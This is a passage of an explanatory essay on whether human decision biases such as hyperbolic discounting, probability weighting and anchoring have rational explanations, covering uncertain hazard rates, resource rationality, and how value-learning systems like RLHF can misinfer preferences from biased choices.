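# Rational explanations of decision biases, and what a system that learns human values should do with them

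## What makes a choice a bias, and what must a rational explanation of it show?

Human decisions depart systematically from the standard theories of rational choice. People grow impatient as a reward comes near, overpay for long shots, and shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Since the 1970s psychologists have reported dozens of such patterns, usually calling them cognitive biases. Researchers in economics, psychology, neuroscience and biology have derived many of the same patterns from sensible responses to an uncertain world, to noisy signals in the brain, or to the time and effort that thinking takes. Whether these patterns are mistakes also matters in practice, because engineers build AI systems that infer what people want from their choices, and any such system must rely on assumptions about which choices were mistakes.

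Calling a choice a "bias" implies that it is an error, but it takes further argument to show that a choice is an error just because it departs from some standard. The neutral word is "deviation", meaning a systematic departure from a benchmark of rational choice. A departure is systematic if it goes in the same direction each time, unlike noise, which falls evenly on either side of the right answer.

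### The benchmark

For risky choices the benchmark is expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in 1944. As Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, state it, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. With a finite list of possible outcomes, the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

where p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and u(o) measures how good that outcome is from the agent's own point of view.

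For choices over time, economists mostly use the discounted-utility model that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. It gives a benefit k periods away the weight

D(k) = (1 / (1 + ρ))^k

where ρ is the person's discount rate. This is exponential discounting. Each extra period of waiting takes off the same proportion of the value, whether the wait begins today or in ten years. So the choice between two dated rewards depends on the gap between them and never on how far off the pair is, and an agent who plans to wait for the larger one will still want to wait when the day comes.

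The case for exponential discounting is weaker than its place in the textbooks suggests, so a departure from it is, by itself, poor evidence of a mistake. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) trace the model's history in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. Samuelson, who proposed it, called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility, and he denied that the model had any connection with welfare. Tjalling Koopmans did much for its reputation by deriving it from axioms in 1960, but he didn't claim that it was psychologically or normatively plausible either. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound-interest formula. They also observe that people who depart from it don't regard their choices as errors, whereas many of the famous violations of expected utility break principles that people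 think they should follow.

### Three deviations in small numbers

Hyperbolic discounting means discounting at a rate that falls with delay. In its simplest form a reward at delay t keeps the fraction 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where k sets the steepness. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the standard illustration, with k equal to 1 per day. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, the person values tomorrow's $110 at $55 and takes the $100. Now push both rewards back by thirty days. The $100 is worth 100/31, or about $3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about $3.44, so the person prefers to wait. When the thirtieth day arrives the preference flips back to the immediate $100. That flip is a preference reversal. A k of 1 per day is far too steep to be realistic, but with these sums any k above 0.1 produces the same reversal.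 An exponential discounter might take the $100 or hold out for the $110, depending on ρ, but would have to do the same in both cases. (One proposed justification for the hyperbolic curve is uncertainty about the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a promised reward disappears before it arrives.)

Probability weighting means acting as if small probabilities were larger, and large ones smaller, than they are. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) reported that the weights people put on outcomes are generally lower than the probabilities, except when the probabilities are low, and suggested that this exception helps to explain the appeal of both gambling and insurance. Someone who treats a 1% chance as if it were 3% will pay $2 for a 1% chance of winning $100, even though its expected value is only $1. The same person will pay $2 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. Expected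 utility theory can explain both purchases only if the person's utility function is concave just below their present wealth and convex just above it, which is a strange assumption over a range of $200. If the person also treats a 99% chance as if it were 95%, they will take a sure $96 over a 99% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $99.

Anchoring belongs to a different family, heuristics, which are quick rules that use little information and computation. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* describes anchoring as a process in which a number already on someone's mind pulls their next numerical estimate toward it, even when that number may be irrelevant to the question. Imagine two shoppers who want the same things from a bicycle and know equally much about second-hand ones, enough to put a fair price at $200. One has just seen a $400 model and settles on $230, while the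 other has just seen a $100 model and settles on $175. The seller asks $210, so the first shopper buys and the second walks away. This difference is hard to attribute to taste, whereas a difference in impatience might be.

### Where in a decision a deviation can arise

A choice reflects at least four things: the person's goals, their beliefs about the world, the way their brain represents the relevant quantities, and the procedure that turns all of this into an action. Any of them can produce a deviation. The buyer of the lottery ticket may enjoy the draw, so that his $2 buys entertainment as well as a chance of money. He may believe the odds are better than they are. His brain may encode 1% so coarsely that he hardly distinguishes it from nearby probabilities. Or he may simplify the problem by thinking mainly about the best and worst cases. The purchase looks the same each time, but correct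 information about the odds would stop only the buyer with the false belief, and the buyer who enjoys the draw has made no mistake.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, formalize this idea by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time. The equation values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows. Changing the probabilities of what follows produces an illusion of control or optimism. Distorting the rewards produces loss aversion, and changing the discount produces various kinds of short-sightedness. Making the agent only likely, rather than certain, to choose the best action produces noise. The scheme has no separate term for noisy encoding, so a noisily encoded probability would appear as a false belief.

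### From bounded to resource rationality

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a rational decision strategy has to suit both the structure of the environment and the limits of its user's mind. He is best known for satisficing, the rule of taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of a person facing seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five. This is bounded rationality in Simon's sense. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman also wrote of bounded rationality, but described it through the biases that heuristics produce. Lieder and Griffiths complain that work in this tradition often uses the phrase without stating what the limits are or how they constrain performance, which leaves the phrase compatible with almost any mechanism.

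Two programmes then developed in parallel. John Anderson's rational analysis, from 1990, starts with the problem a mental faculty has to solve. The researcher specifies the goal, models the environment to which the faculty is adapted, assumes as little as possible about computational limits, derives the optimal behaviour, compares it with the data, and revises. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, groups this method with David Marr's levels of analysis and Roger Shepard's universal laws of cognition. Rational analysis has produced good accounts of the gambler's fallacy and confirmation bias, often by showing that the laboratory task differs from the environment people's strategies are adapted to. Because it assumes so little about computational limits, it does not explain biases that come from those limits.

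Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators took up Simon's point about the environment more directly. They use the term "ecological rationality" for the fit between a decision rule and the structure of the environment in which someone uses it. On this view, people have a set of simple heuristics, each of which works well in environments whose structure suits it.

Resource rationality, the programme of Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, extends Anderson's method to count the time and other resources that thinking uses. A person is resource-rational if, out of all the decision procedures their brain can run, they use the one with the best expected result after the value of those resources is subtracted. The idea comes from bounded optimality in AI research, where a program is optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution,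 childhood development and learning have mostly done the calculation of which procedure is best in advance, so they do not suppose that anyone works through it before deciding.

Resource rationality and ecological rationality overlap, but they justify shortcuts differently. If thinking took no time or effort, a shortcut whose only merit was saving effort would lose its resource-rational justification. An ecological justification could still hold, because in some environments a simple rule predicts more accurately than a procedure that uses more data less well. Their methods also differ. Researchers on ecological rationality have collected candidate heuristics and asked where each one works. A resource-rational analysis specifies the available mental operations and the time and effort they take, then derives the heuristic from those.

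Lieder and Griffiths conclude that "cognitive bias" should mean a violation of resource rationality, and no longer a violation of logic, probability theory or expected utility. Many deviations from those older standards would then not count as biases. But earlier in the same article they describe resource rationality as a methodological device rather than a finished standard for judging people, which is in tension with the new definition. They acknowledge that the definition can be applied only once someone has established what resources thinking uses and what its limits are.

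### Fit, optimality and endorsement

A rational explanation of a deviation can therefore claim up to three separate things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model fits what people do, since infinitely many mechanisms could generate any given set of behaviour. A stronger claim is that the behaviour is optimal, meaning the best available under a constraint that people actually face. Lieder and Griffiths do not count heuristics that are optimal only under hypothetical limits. They also warn that a researcher who may revise the assumed limits whenever the data disagree can end up rationalising plainly irrational behaviour. Optimality also comes in degrees. In a set of gambling tasks, Lieder found that people's decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

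A person endorses a choice if they themselves would stand by it on reflection. Fitting a curve to their behaviour cannot show this, and neither can proving that the behaviour was optimal for a goal that a theorist has attributed to them.

Evans and colleagues mention a man who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regards his smoking as regrettable. A hyperbolic curve fitted to his record might predict his purchases very well, even though he doesn't endorse the behaviour. The curve could predict them just as well if his behaviour also weren't optimal. This would be the case if he knew the health risks and had found that he smokes much less on days when he leaves his wallet at home, which takes almost no effort, but usually took it anyway. Leaving it at home would be a better policy by the values he professes, and no shortage of time, information or mental effort would explain why he doesn't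 follow it.

### Value learners and the Boltzmann model

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, judgments or feedback. Recommender systems do this with clicks. Developers of chatbots do it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the system fits a reward function to their preferences. Either way the learner needs an assumption about how wants turn into choices, and the usual one is the Boltzmann model. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write it as

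P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility, so the parameter β sets how reliably people choose the better option. They choose at random when β = 0 and get closer to always choosing the better option as β grows. If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, a person with β = 1 picks it about 73% of the time and a person with β = 3 about 95% of the time. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard practice is to use a single fixed β, which amounts to treating every departure from the person's true preferences as uniform random noise.

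When people's departures from the better option are systematic, the learner can infer the wrong preference. The Boltzmann model assumes that people choose the better of two options more than half the time, so the learner infers that they prefer whichever option they choose more often. If people choose a tempting option two times out of three, even though they prefer the other, the learner concludes that the tempting option is worth more, by ln 2/β. Adjusting β changes the size of that gap but not its sign, and more observations of the same kind make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

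Evans and colleagues simulated such a case, in which a diner ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that allows only for noise infers a preference for doughnuts and attributes the café visit to chance. Their own model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, instead gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café, a suitably modest figure after only three meals. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a learner that treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy sometimes did worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. In further simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that estimating β from the data helped, but that a tuned β could not always capture a systematic bias.

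Some theorists defend the Boltzmann model as an account of bounded rationality, in which people spend energy finding out which option is best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) argues that the model does not capture human limits, because a perfectly Boltzmann person would need to know exactly what every action is worth and would err only when choosing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose resource rationality as a better starting point. A learner built on it would expect people to limit how much they think, and would give more weight to decisions they spent longer on. It would attribute to them the preferences they would act on if they were more thoughtful and better informed, which assumes that people would endorse those preferences over the ones they act on now.

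## Does an uncertain hazard rate explain hyperbolic discounting?

A promised reward may never arrive. The payer can go bankrupt, a rival can eat the food, and the person waiting can die. Even someone who doesn't mind waiting should therefore value a promised reward less than one in hand. The evolutionary theorist Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this reasoning can produce an exactly hyperbolic curve, provided the person is unsure how large the risk is. His derivation is short and correct, but it does not explain preference reversals, which are the main reason for calling hyperbolic discounting irrational.

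### From a doubtful promise to a hyperbola

Suppose to begin with that the person knows the hazard rate, λ, and that it never changes. In a short time dt, a reward that still exists has a chance λ·dt of disappearing. So s(t), the probability that it survives to time t, obeys

ds/dt = −λ · s(t), which gives s(t) = e^(−λt)

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, multiplies the reward by this probability, which gives exponential discounting. With λ = 0.02 per day, a promised reward loses about 2% of its value for each day of delay. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, make the same point about reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. Designers usually pick a single discount factor γ per step, which amounts to assuming a known hazard rate of −ln γ.

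Now suppose that λ is constant but the person doesn't know it. They should average over the possible values, weighting each by p(λ), their prior belief in it:

s(t) = ∫ p(λ) · e^(−λt) dλ

In Sozou's central case the prior is itself exponential, p(λ) = (1/k) · e^(−λ/k). This makes low hazard rates likelier than high ones and has a mean of k. Putting it into the average, and integrating from zero to infinity, gives

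s(t) = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the simplest hyperbolic curve, and its k is now the hazard rate that the person expects on average.

The curve flattens because dangerous promises fail early. If half of all promises are perfectly safe and the other half have a hazard rate of 0.4 per day, the average hazard rate starts at 0.2, and about 16% of all promises fail on the first day. By day 10 hardly any of the dangerous ones are left, so only about 0.6% of the surviving promises fail on the following day, even though no individual promise has become safer. The same thing happens with any spread of hazard rates, and the average hazard rate among the survivors falls at a speed equal to the variance of their hazard rates.

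The exact shape depends on the prior. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give the result for a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. With mean m and shape n,

s(t) = (1 + mt/n)^(−n), and the discount rate at delay t is m / (1 + mt/n)

Setting n = 1 gives Sozou's hyperbola. As n grows, the prior narrows around m and the curve approaches the exponential. With a mean hazard of 0.2 per day, a reward thirty days away keeps 28% of its value when n = 1/2, 14% when n = 1, 2.6% when n = 4, and 0.25% when the person is certain of the hazard. Being less sure of the hazard makes people more patient about distant rewards, because the hazard might turn out to be low.

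Fedus and colleagues note, following Sozou, that other priors give other discount functions, which weakens the evidence from curve-fitting. If choices follow 1/(1 + kt), a researcher can work out which prior people would need to hold, but still has to find out whether they hold it. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* helps by splitting Sozou's account into two assumptions. The first is that people's subjective probability of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay. The second is that they value the reward at its expected value under that probability, with no further discount for a plain dislike of waiting.

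### What happens when the day comes

In Sozou's example, he might prefer a bottle of wine in three months to a cake in two months, but prefer the cake now to the wine in one month. Both choices maximise his expected reward if the wine is worth one and a half cakes and k is 1 per month, so that the chances of getting a reward after zero, one, two and three months are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Wine in one month then has an expected value of 0.75 cakes, which is less than the one cake he can have now. Wine in three months has an expected value of 0.375 cakes, which is more than the 0.333 for cake in two months.

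But he makes both choices today, about two different pairs of promises. To reverse his preference, he would have to choose the wine due in three months, wait two months, and then want the cake. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, observe that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" for both the pattern across decision problems and the pattern within a single problem over time.

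Someone who goes on averaging correctly will show only the pattern across problems. If a promise has survived to time s, that is evidence of a low hazard rate. By Bayes' rule the person multiplies the prior by e^(−λs), the probability of surviving that long at each value of λ. This leaves another exponential distribution, with mean

k / (1 + ks)

From then on, the chance of surviving to a later time t is (1 + ks)/(1 + kt). The numerator is the same for every future reward, so it cancels out of any comparison between two of them. The person therefore still prefers whichever reward they preferred at the start.

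Suppose two people, both with k = 0.2 per day, are choosing between $100 on day 30 and $130 on day 40. One updates in this way. The other resets, applying the original prior each day as though the promise were new. As long as the promise survives, they value the two options as follows.

| Day | Resetting: $100 | Resetting: $130 | Updating: $100 | Updating: $130 | Updated mean hazard per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
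| 0 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 0.040 |
| 30 | 100.0 | 43.3 | 100.0 | 101.1 | 0.029 |

Both people begin by slightly preferring the $130. The resetting person switches preference before day 2 and takes the $100 on day 30. By then, the updating person has seen that the promise still holds after a month, so they value the $130 at about $101 and wait.

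Resetting costs little in this example because the two options were nearly equal all along, but it can cost much more. On day 30, the resetting person would take $100 over $290 ten days later, because they divide the delayed amount by three and so value it at about $97. The updating person would value the same $290 at about $226.

Resetting on day 30 would be right if a new stranger made a new offer, since the person would know nothing yet about that stranger's reliability. It would also be right if the hazard rate changed at random every day, so that yesterday's survival carried no information about tomorrow's risk. But in that case the person should have discounted exponentially from the start, because the hyperbola depends on a hazard rate that persists. If the rate does persist, 30 days of survival is evidence about it, and the person should take that evidence into account on day 30.

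In Fedus and colleagues' model, the environment draws a hazard rate at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. They show that a policy has the same value in this environment as in one with no hazard and the matching discount function. This equivalence holds for values calculated at the first step of the episode. A learning agent that recalculated its hyperbolic values at each later step, treating that step as time zero, would be doing the same thing as the resetting person.

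### Consistent plans and rational changes of mind

The economists Omar Azfar and Yoram Halevy concluded that a discount rate that falls with delay need not be a sign of inconsistency. Halevy's *Diminishing Impatience* (2005) summarises Azfar's model, which adds ordinary exponential impatience to Sozou's unknown constant hazard. In this model, an observer sees a discount rate that falls with delay, but the person carries out every plan.

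Halevy's own theorem is more general. It concerns a person who adds up utility over time, maximises its expected value and updates by Bayes' rule. Whatever form the hazard takes, such a person sticks to their plans if and only if their pure time preference (the discounting that would remain if nothing could go wrong) is exponential. Their total discount rate at delay t is then ρ + r(t), where ρ is the constant rate of pure impatience and r(t) is the hazard rate, so their impatience declines with delay exactly when the hazard rate does.

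The uncertainty has to be about a hazard for choices to stay consistent over time. In 2001, Martin Weitzman derived the same kind of declining curve from uncertainty about the discount rate, to argue that governments should use lower rates for distant projects. Halevy, crediting Azfar, notes that Weitzman's framework leads to inconsistent choices. Nobody learns anything about the correct rate of pure time preference from seeing a project survive for ten years, so there is no updating that would keep people to their original plan.

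Halevy's simplest example has two kinds of promise, those that payers keep and those that they break. If a fraction r of promises are the broken kind, any delay multiplies a reward's value by 1 − r, and the only other discounting comes from pure impatience. Economists call the resulting curve quasi-hyperbolic, because it drops sharply between now and later and then falls exponentially. A person who finds the money there on the first payment date concludes that this payer keeps promises, and so waits for the larger sum as planned.

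Death is harder to explain this way because its hazard rises with age after childhood. Halevy assumes that people don't know how frail they are, so each year they survive is evidence that they are robust. If they learn this fast enough, their subjective hazard falls even as they get older. With an exponential prior over frailty, this requires the hazard a person initially expects to exceed the rate at which mortality grows with age. In the mortality curve that Tannira and Bettencourt use for adults, the age-dependent part grows by about 9% a year, so a person would initially have to expect a death hazard of more than 0.09 per year, whereas the curve's hazard at age 20 is about 0.0006. A much wider prior would satisfy the condition with realistic average mortality, but only if almost everyone had a very low risk of death and a few people had a very high one. Halevy's argument is therefore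 far more convincing for broken promises than for death.

Dasgupta and Maskin, by contrast, try to explain why people change their minds. In their example, many of us, asked in February, would rather do seven hours of tax paperwork on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but put it off when April arrives. Sozou's model can't produce this reversal, whether the two options share a single hazard or can disappear separately. Dasgupta and Maskin add that it predicts the opposite, with a person who updates their estimate of the hazard becoming more resolved to stick to the plan. This is true if each option can disappear separately, because seeing two promises survive is better evidence of a low hazard than seeing one. But it is too strong if a single hazard threatens both options, since the comparison between them then doesn't change at all.

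In Dasgupta and Maskin's own model, the uncertainty shifts from whether a reward will arrive to when it will. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush but not both. The blackberries have more calories and will probably ripen later, though either crop might ripen early, and crows might eat everything first. Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and due on day 5, and the blackberries are worth 125 and due on day 10. Seen from day 0, each crop has an 8% chance of ripening on any given day before it is due, and the crows arrive at a known hazard rate of 0.1 per day. By their formula, the blackberries are worth 72.4 on day 0 and the raspberries 67.9, so the bird starts by waiting for the blackberries.

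Much of the blackberries' appeal comes from the 80% chance that they will ripen before day 10. If neither crop has ripened by day 5, that chance has fallen to 67% and the blackberries are worth 90.9, while the raspberries are ready to eat and worth 100. The bird's preference has already changed by then, between day 2 and day 3. If early ripening had been impossible, the bird would have preferred the raspberries throughout.

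A bird that switches in this way has made no mistake, because it is responding to disappointing news. On day 0 it would have had no reason to bind itself to the blackberries. This result depends on how likely each reward is to arrive early. At each moment, if neither reward has come yet, the sooner reward must be at least as likely as the later one to arrive right then. The later reward must also be likely enough that its greater size makes up for any difference. If only the raspberries could ripen in the first few days, waiting through those days would be bad news only about the raspberries, and the bird would have no reason to switch to them.

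### Wanting to be held to a plan

People sometimes pay to prevent their own changes of mind. Dasgupta and Maskin mention savers who put money into Christmas accounts that they can't draw on early. These savers don't endorse their later urge to spend. Someone who was just updating their estimate of the hazard rate wouldn't want such an account, and neither would the blackbird.

Dasgupta and Maskin offer an evolutionary explanation. Animals can judge how big a reward is and roughly when it is due, but they can't observe the whole distribution of possible arrival times. Natural selection therefore gives them an urge that suits the typical distribution. When nothing can arrive early, the same urge makes them choose badly.

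Laboratory pigeons are in that situation. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green, and later George Ainslie, let pigeons choose between a small amount of food soon and a larger amount later. The birds could change their choice partway through unless they had pecked a third key at the start. In Dasgupta and Maskin's summary, few birds used this key much in early rounds. Most of the birds that came to use it regularly had often switched from the large reward to the small one, and many of the birds that switched often went on to peck the key and wait for the large reward.

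This fits the theory that an evolved urge misfires in the laboratory and the bird slowly learns to block it. It is still a fit to results that Dasgupta and Maskin already knew. They say themselves that a proper test would examine the decisions a species actually faces, to see whether the timing uncertainty has the right form. They also find it puzzling that evolution gave animals no way of switching off the urge once they had learned that it was misleading. (Animals might instead be following foraging rules that work well in the wild and only look impatient in a two-way laboratory choice.)

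How often people reverse their preferences is less certain than the fame of the phenomenon suggests. Every experiment that Halevy knew of in 2005 had recorded people's choices at a single point in time. *It will be worth it, in the end* sets out the usual inference from such data, which is that people who are patient about a distant pair of rewards and impatient about a near one should switch as the distant pair draws near. That prediction assumes resetting. Someone who updates could give the same two answers at one sitting and never switch. Halevy also cites experiments in which Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Arijit Mukherji found only limited demand for commitment devices. Demand could be limited because reversals are rare, or because people reverse often but don't foresee it.

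### Are the hazards large enough?

If hazard alone explained discounting, a discount factor would be the probability of receiving the delayed reward, and one could ask whether people plausibly believe it. Richard Thaler's subjects in 1981 were typically indifferent between $15 now and $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. Under Sozou's two assumptions, this means they thought they had a 50% chance of receiving the $30, a 25% chance for the $60 and a 15% chance for the $100. Nobody in ordinary health expects to die at anything like that rate. Tannira and Bettencourt estimate that mortality alone generally predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times smaller than those researchers observe in humans and animals.

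Broken promises, spoiled goods and interruptions add to the hazard, but Tannira and Bettencourt think much of the gap comes from elsewhere. In their framework, a person should wait as long as the reward is growing faster than the discount rate, and take it when the two rates are equal. Anything that slows the reward's growth therefore looks like impatience to an observer, which makes it harder to infer preferences from choices. They suggest several such factors, including the opportunity cost of waiting (what else the person could have been doing), volatility and poverty.

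Volatility matters to people who dislike risk. If a resource grows at an average rate g with volatility σ, and the person's relative risk aversion is η, then waiting is worthwhile only while

g − ησ²/2 > discount rate

With η = 2 and a volatility of 30% a year, the penalty is 0.09 per year, roughly 150 times the death hazard of 0.0006 for a 20-year-old. Poverty increases the penalty. If a person needs a minimum ȳ to survive and has y, their effective risk aversion is η · y/(y − ȳ), so someone 10% above the minimum is eleven times as risk-averse as someone far above it. A researcher using standard methods would measure a very high discount rate for that person, even if their underlying impatience were no greater than anyone else's.

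In principle, these forces are large enough to fill the gap. But Tannira and Bettencourt derive what each would do without measuring how much each contributes to actual choices, and they call for experiments that vary the growth, volatility and perishability of rewards separately from the hazards. Also, a promise of $110 tomorrow in a laboratory doesn't fluctuate in size, so volatility could explain impatience about it only if people bring habits from the rest of life into the experiment. Dasgupta and Maskin argue similarly about pigeons, and Halevy suggests that people can't abandon a rule of thumb just because an experimenter says the money is certain.

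Two other regularities are evidence against hazard as a full explanation. People discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, and they often discount losses less steeply than gains. A survival probability multiplies large and small rewards by the same number, so it can't produce the size effect by itself. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that a fixed cost of waiting can. If waiting ten days costs the equivalent of $5, then $13 later is worth only $8, which is less than $10 now, whereas $1,300 later is worth $1,295, which is well above $1,000 now.

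Tannira and Bettencourt use dread to explain why people discount losses and gains differently. Suppose that the worry of waiting for a loss of size L is as bad as losing a further κL per unit of time, and that the ordinary discount rate is γ. At short delays, the person then acts as though the discount rate for losses were only γ − κ. With γ = 0.05 and κ = 0.025, they appear half as impatient about losses as about gains. When κ exceeds γ, they would rather get the loss over with immediately.

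### Do people wait less when promises are doubtful?

The low risk of death doesn't show that hazards are irrelevant, because people may well doubt promises more than they fear death. Several experiments have varied that doubt directly. Halevy cites a 1956 study in which Alvin Mahrer found that children chose delayed rewards more often after he had strengthened their trust in the person making the promise.

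Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin tested the same idea with the marshmallow task, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or get two by waiting. Their 28 children, aged three to five, first did an art project. An experimenter twice promised them better materials and either brought them or came back without them and apologized. The children then had to wait fifteen minutes for the second marshmallow. Those whose experimenter had been reliable waited about twelve minutes on average, compared with about three minutes for the others. Nine of the fourteen children in the reliable group lasted the full fifteen minutes, compared with one of the fourteen in the unreliable group.

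That is a large effect for such a brief experience, and it shows that a child who gives in early may have made a reasonable judgement about an adult. It doesn't show that doubt explains the ordinary level of impatience or its hyperbolic shape. Each child faced only one delay, so the study couldn't measure a discount curve, and two disappointments could have affected the children's mood or their liking for the experimenter as well as their estimate of the hazard.

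Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable varied the distribution of waiting times instead. To see why this should matter, suppose a telephone queue answers every call within ten minutes, with all times equally likely. After five minutes on hold, the expected remaining wait has fallen from five minutes to two and a half, so the caller has more reason to stay than at the start. Suppose another queue answers 90% of calls within two minutes and the other 10% after an hour. The expected wait is about seven minutes at first, but after two minutes without an answer it is 58 minutes, so a caller who had decided to hold can then hang up without being inconsistent.

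McGuire and Kable paid people small rewards for waiting in both kinds of environment, one with delays spread evenly up to a limit and one with a few very long delays. People learned from experience to persist in the first and give up sooner in the second. Like Dasgupta and Maskin's blackbird, people can change their minds for good reasons when arrival times are uncertain. But this justification applies only when the arrival date is uncertain, so it doesn't cover the reversal between $100 on day 30 and $130 on day 40, where both dates are fixed.

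A 1995 experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma is harder to reconcile with Sozou's account. When both payments were certain, 82% of people chose 100 guilders now over 110 guilders in four weeks, but only 37% chose the 100 guilders when both dates were moved back 26 weeks, which is the familiar pattern. Other groups were offered the same pairs with only a 50% chance of getting whichever payment they chose. In these groups, 39% chose the 100 guilders when it was immediate and 33% chose it when both dates were 26 weeks later, so the extra preference for immediate payment almost disappeared.

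If people value a delayed reward at its amount times its chance of arriving, halving the chances of both rewards should not change their choice, because the factor of one half cancels. It should not affect a dislike of waiting either. Keren and Roelofsma's result therefore counts against the second of Sozou's two assumptions, that people use expected values, but it supports the broader idea that people treat delay as a kind of risk. An immediate payment is attractive partly because it is certain, and it loses that advantage once it is a gamble too. To fit these data, the hazard account has to explain hyperbolic discounting by assuming another deviation, that people weight probabilities unevenly and give certainty too much weight.

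Cavatorta and Groom (2019) also go beyond Sozou's risk-neutral setting. They treat doubt about whether a promise is credible as a separate discounting effect, on top of pure time preference, and show that it makes the effective discount rate fall as the wait gets longer. Hyperbolic pure time preference would produce the same decline even if everyone agreed that the payment was guaranteed. The two explanations should therefore make different predictions when a guarantee is fully believable, though it is hard for an experimenter to know when a guarantee meets that condition.

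### Hyperbolas without hazards

Someone who faces no hazard and is perfectly patient can still discount hyperbolically if they find the future hard to imagine. Suppose that a person estimates what a future reward will be worth to them by picturing it, and that the picture is blurrier the further off the reward is. Let the error in the picture have variance σ²t, growing in proportion to the delay, and let past experience tell the person that rewards vary around zero with variance v. The best estimate combines the picture with that experience, and gives the picture the weight

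v / (v + σ²t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ²/v

On average, the person acts as though a reward at delay t were worth 1/(1 + αt) of its full value. This is the same curve Sozou derived, but here it comes from the person's imprecise forecast of the reward instead of the risk of losing it.

Unlike an uncertain hazard, blur also produces systematic reversals. With α = 0.2 per day, the average valuations of $100 on day 30 and $130 on day 40 match the resetting column of the table above, including the switch. But here the person switches because they see each reward more clearly as its date approaches, not because they ignore evidence. On day 30 the $100 is perfectly clear, while the $130 is still ten days away. The person would regard the change as new information and would not want to commit to an older, worse estimate, so this explanation, like Halevy's, has trouble with Christmas accounts.

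The derivation has two limits. First, estimates shrink towards whatever the person regards as typical, so the result looks like discounting only if a typical reward is worth close to nothing. Someone used to rewards of around $50 would overvalue a distant $20. Second, the derivation depends on uncertainty about the reward's value, but most experiments state the amounts exactly. A person offered $130 knows the figure, although they may be unsure what having it will be like.

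Samuel Gershman and Rahul Bhui developed this idea in 2020 by assuming that people can choose how hard to think. Picturing a future reward more clearly takes more mental effort, which is more worthwhile when the stakes are higher. People should therefore picture large rewards more clearly and discount them less, which is the size effect that a hazard alone can't explain. The theory also links the size effect to how random people's choices are, and Gershman and Bhui found signs of this link in two existing datasets and a new experiment.

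Other accounts don't assume that people calculate an optimal choice. According to Halevy's summary, Ariel Rubinstein proposed that people compare options one feature at a time. If neither option is better in both amount and date, they check whether the amounts or the dates are similar, and if so they decide by the other feature. Delays of thirty and thirty-one days seem similar, so people choose the larger sum, but today and tomorrow seem different, so the date still matters.

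Halevy also describes experiments by Daniel Read, who found that people discount more in total over an interval when it is divided into parts. Survival probabilities can't produce this effect, because the chance that a promise lasts a year is the same however the year is divided. It equals, for example, the chance that the promise lasts six months multiplied by the chance that it then lasts another six. Read's results also contradict the predictions of hyperbolic discounting, so the curve that Sozou derived may not describe how Read's subjects discounted.

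Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea made the most direct attempt to test whether the hyperbolic curve appears without delay. They gave people valuation problems that required the same sort of calculation as discounting but involved no delay in payment. For example, someone might have to say what $100 is worth after shrinking by 4% at each of a number of steps. The correct answers follow an exponential curve, with $96 left after one step, about $61 after twelve and about $13 after fifty. Someone who finds the calculation difficult and leans towards the middle might say $85, $60 and $30, which is too steep at first and too flat later. Enke, Graeber and Oprea found this hyperbolic pattern in nearly the same form in their tasks without delay as in real choices about delayed money. It was stronger in people whose answers were inconsistent or who were unsure of them, and it grew when the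 problems were made more complicated.

In a task without delay, neither a hazard nor a dislike of waiting can justify the pattern. It is a bias in the strict sense, because the person would accept the correct answer if someone showed them the working. This error could lead people whose real preferences are exponential to make hyperbolic choices about delayed money. The finding doesn't rule out a role for hazards in settings where the chooser isn't working out compound interest, such as when a four-year-old is offered a marshmallow or when the subject is a pigeon.

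## Can noisy or efficient coding explain probability weighting?

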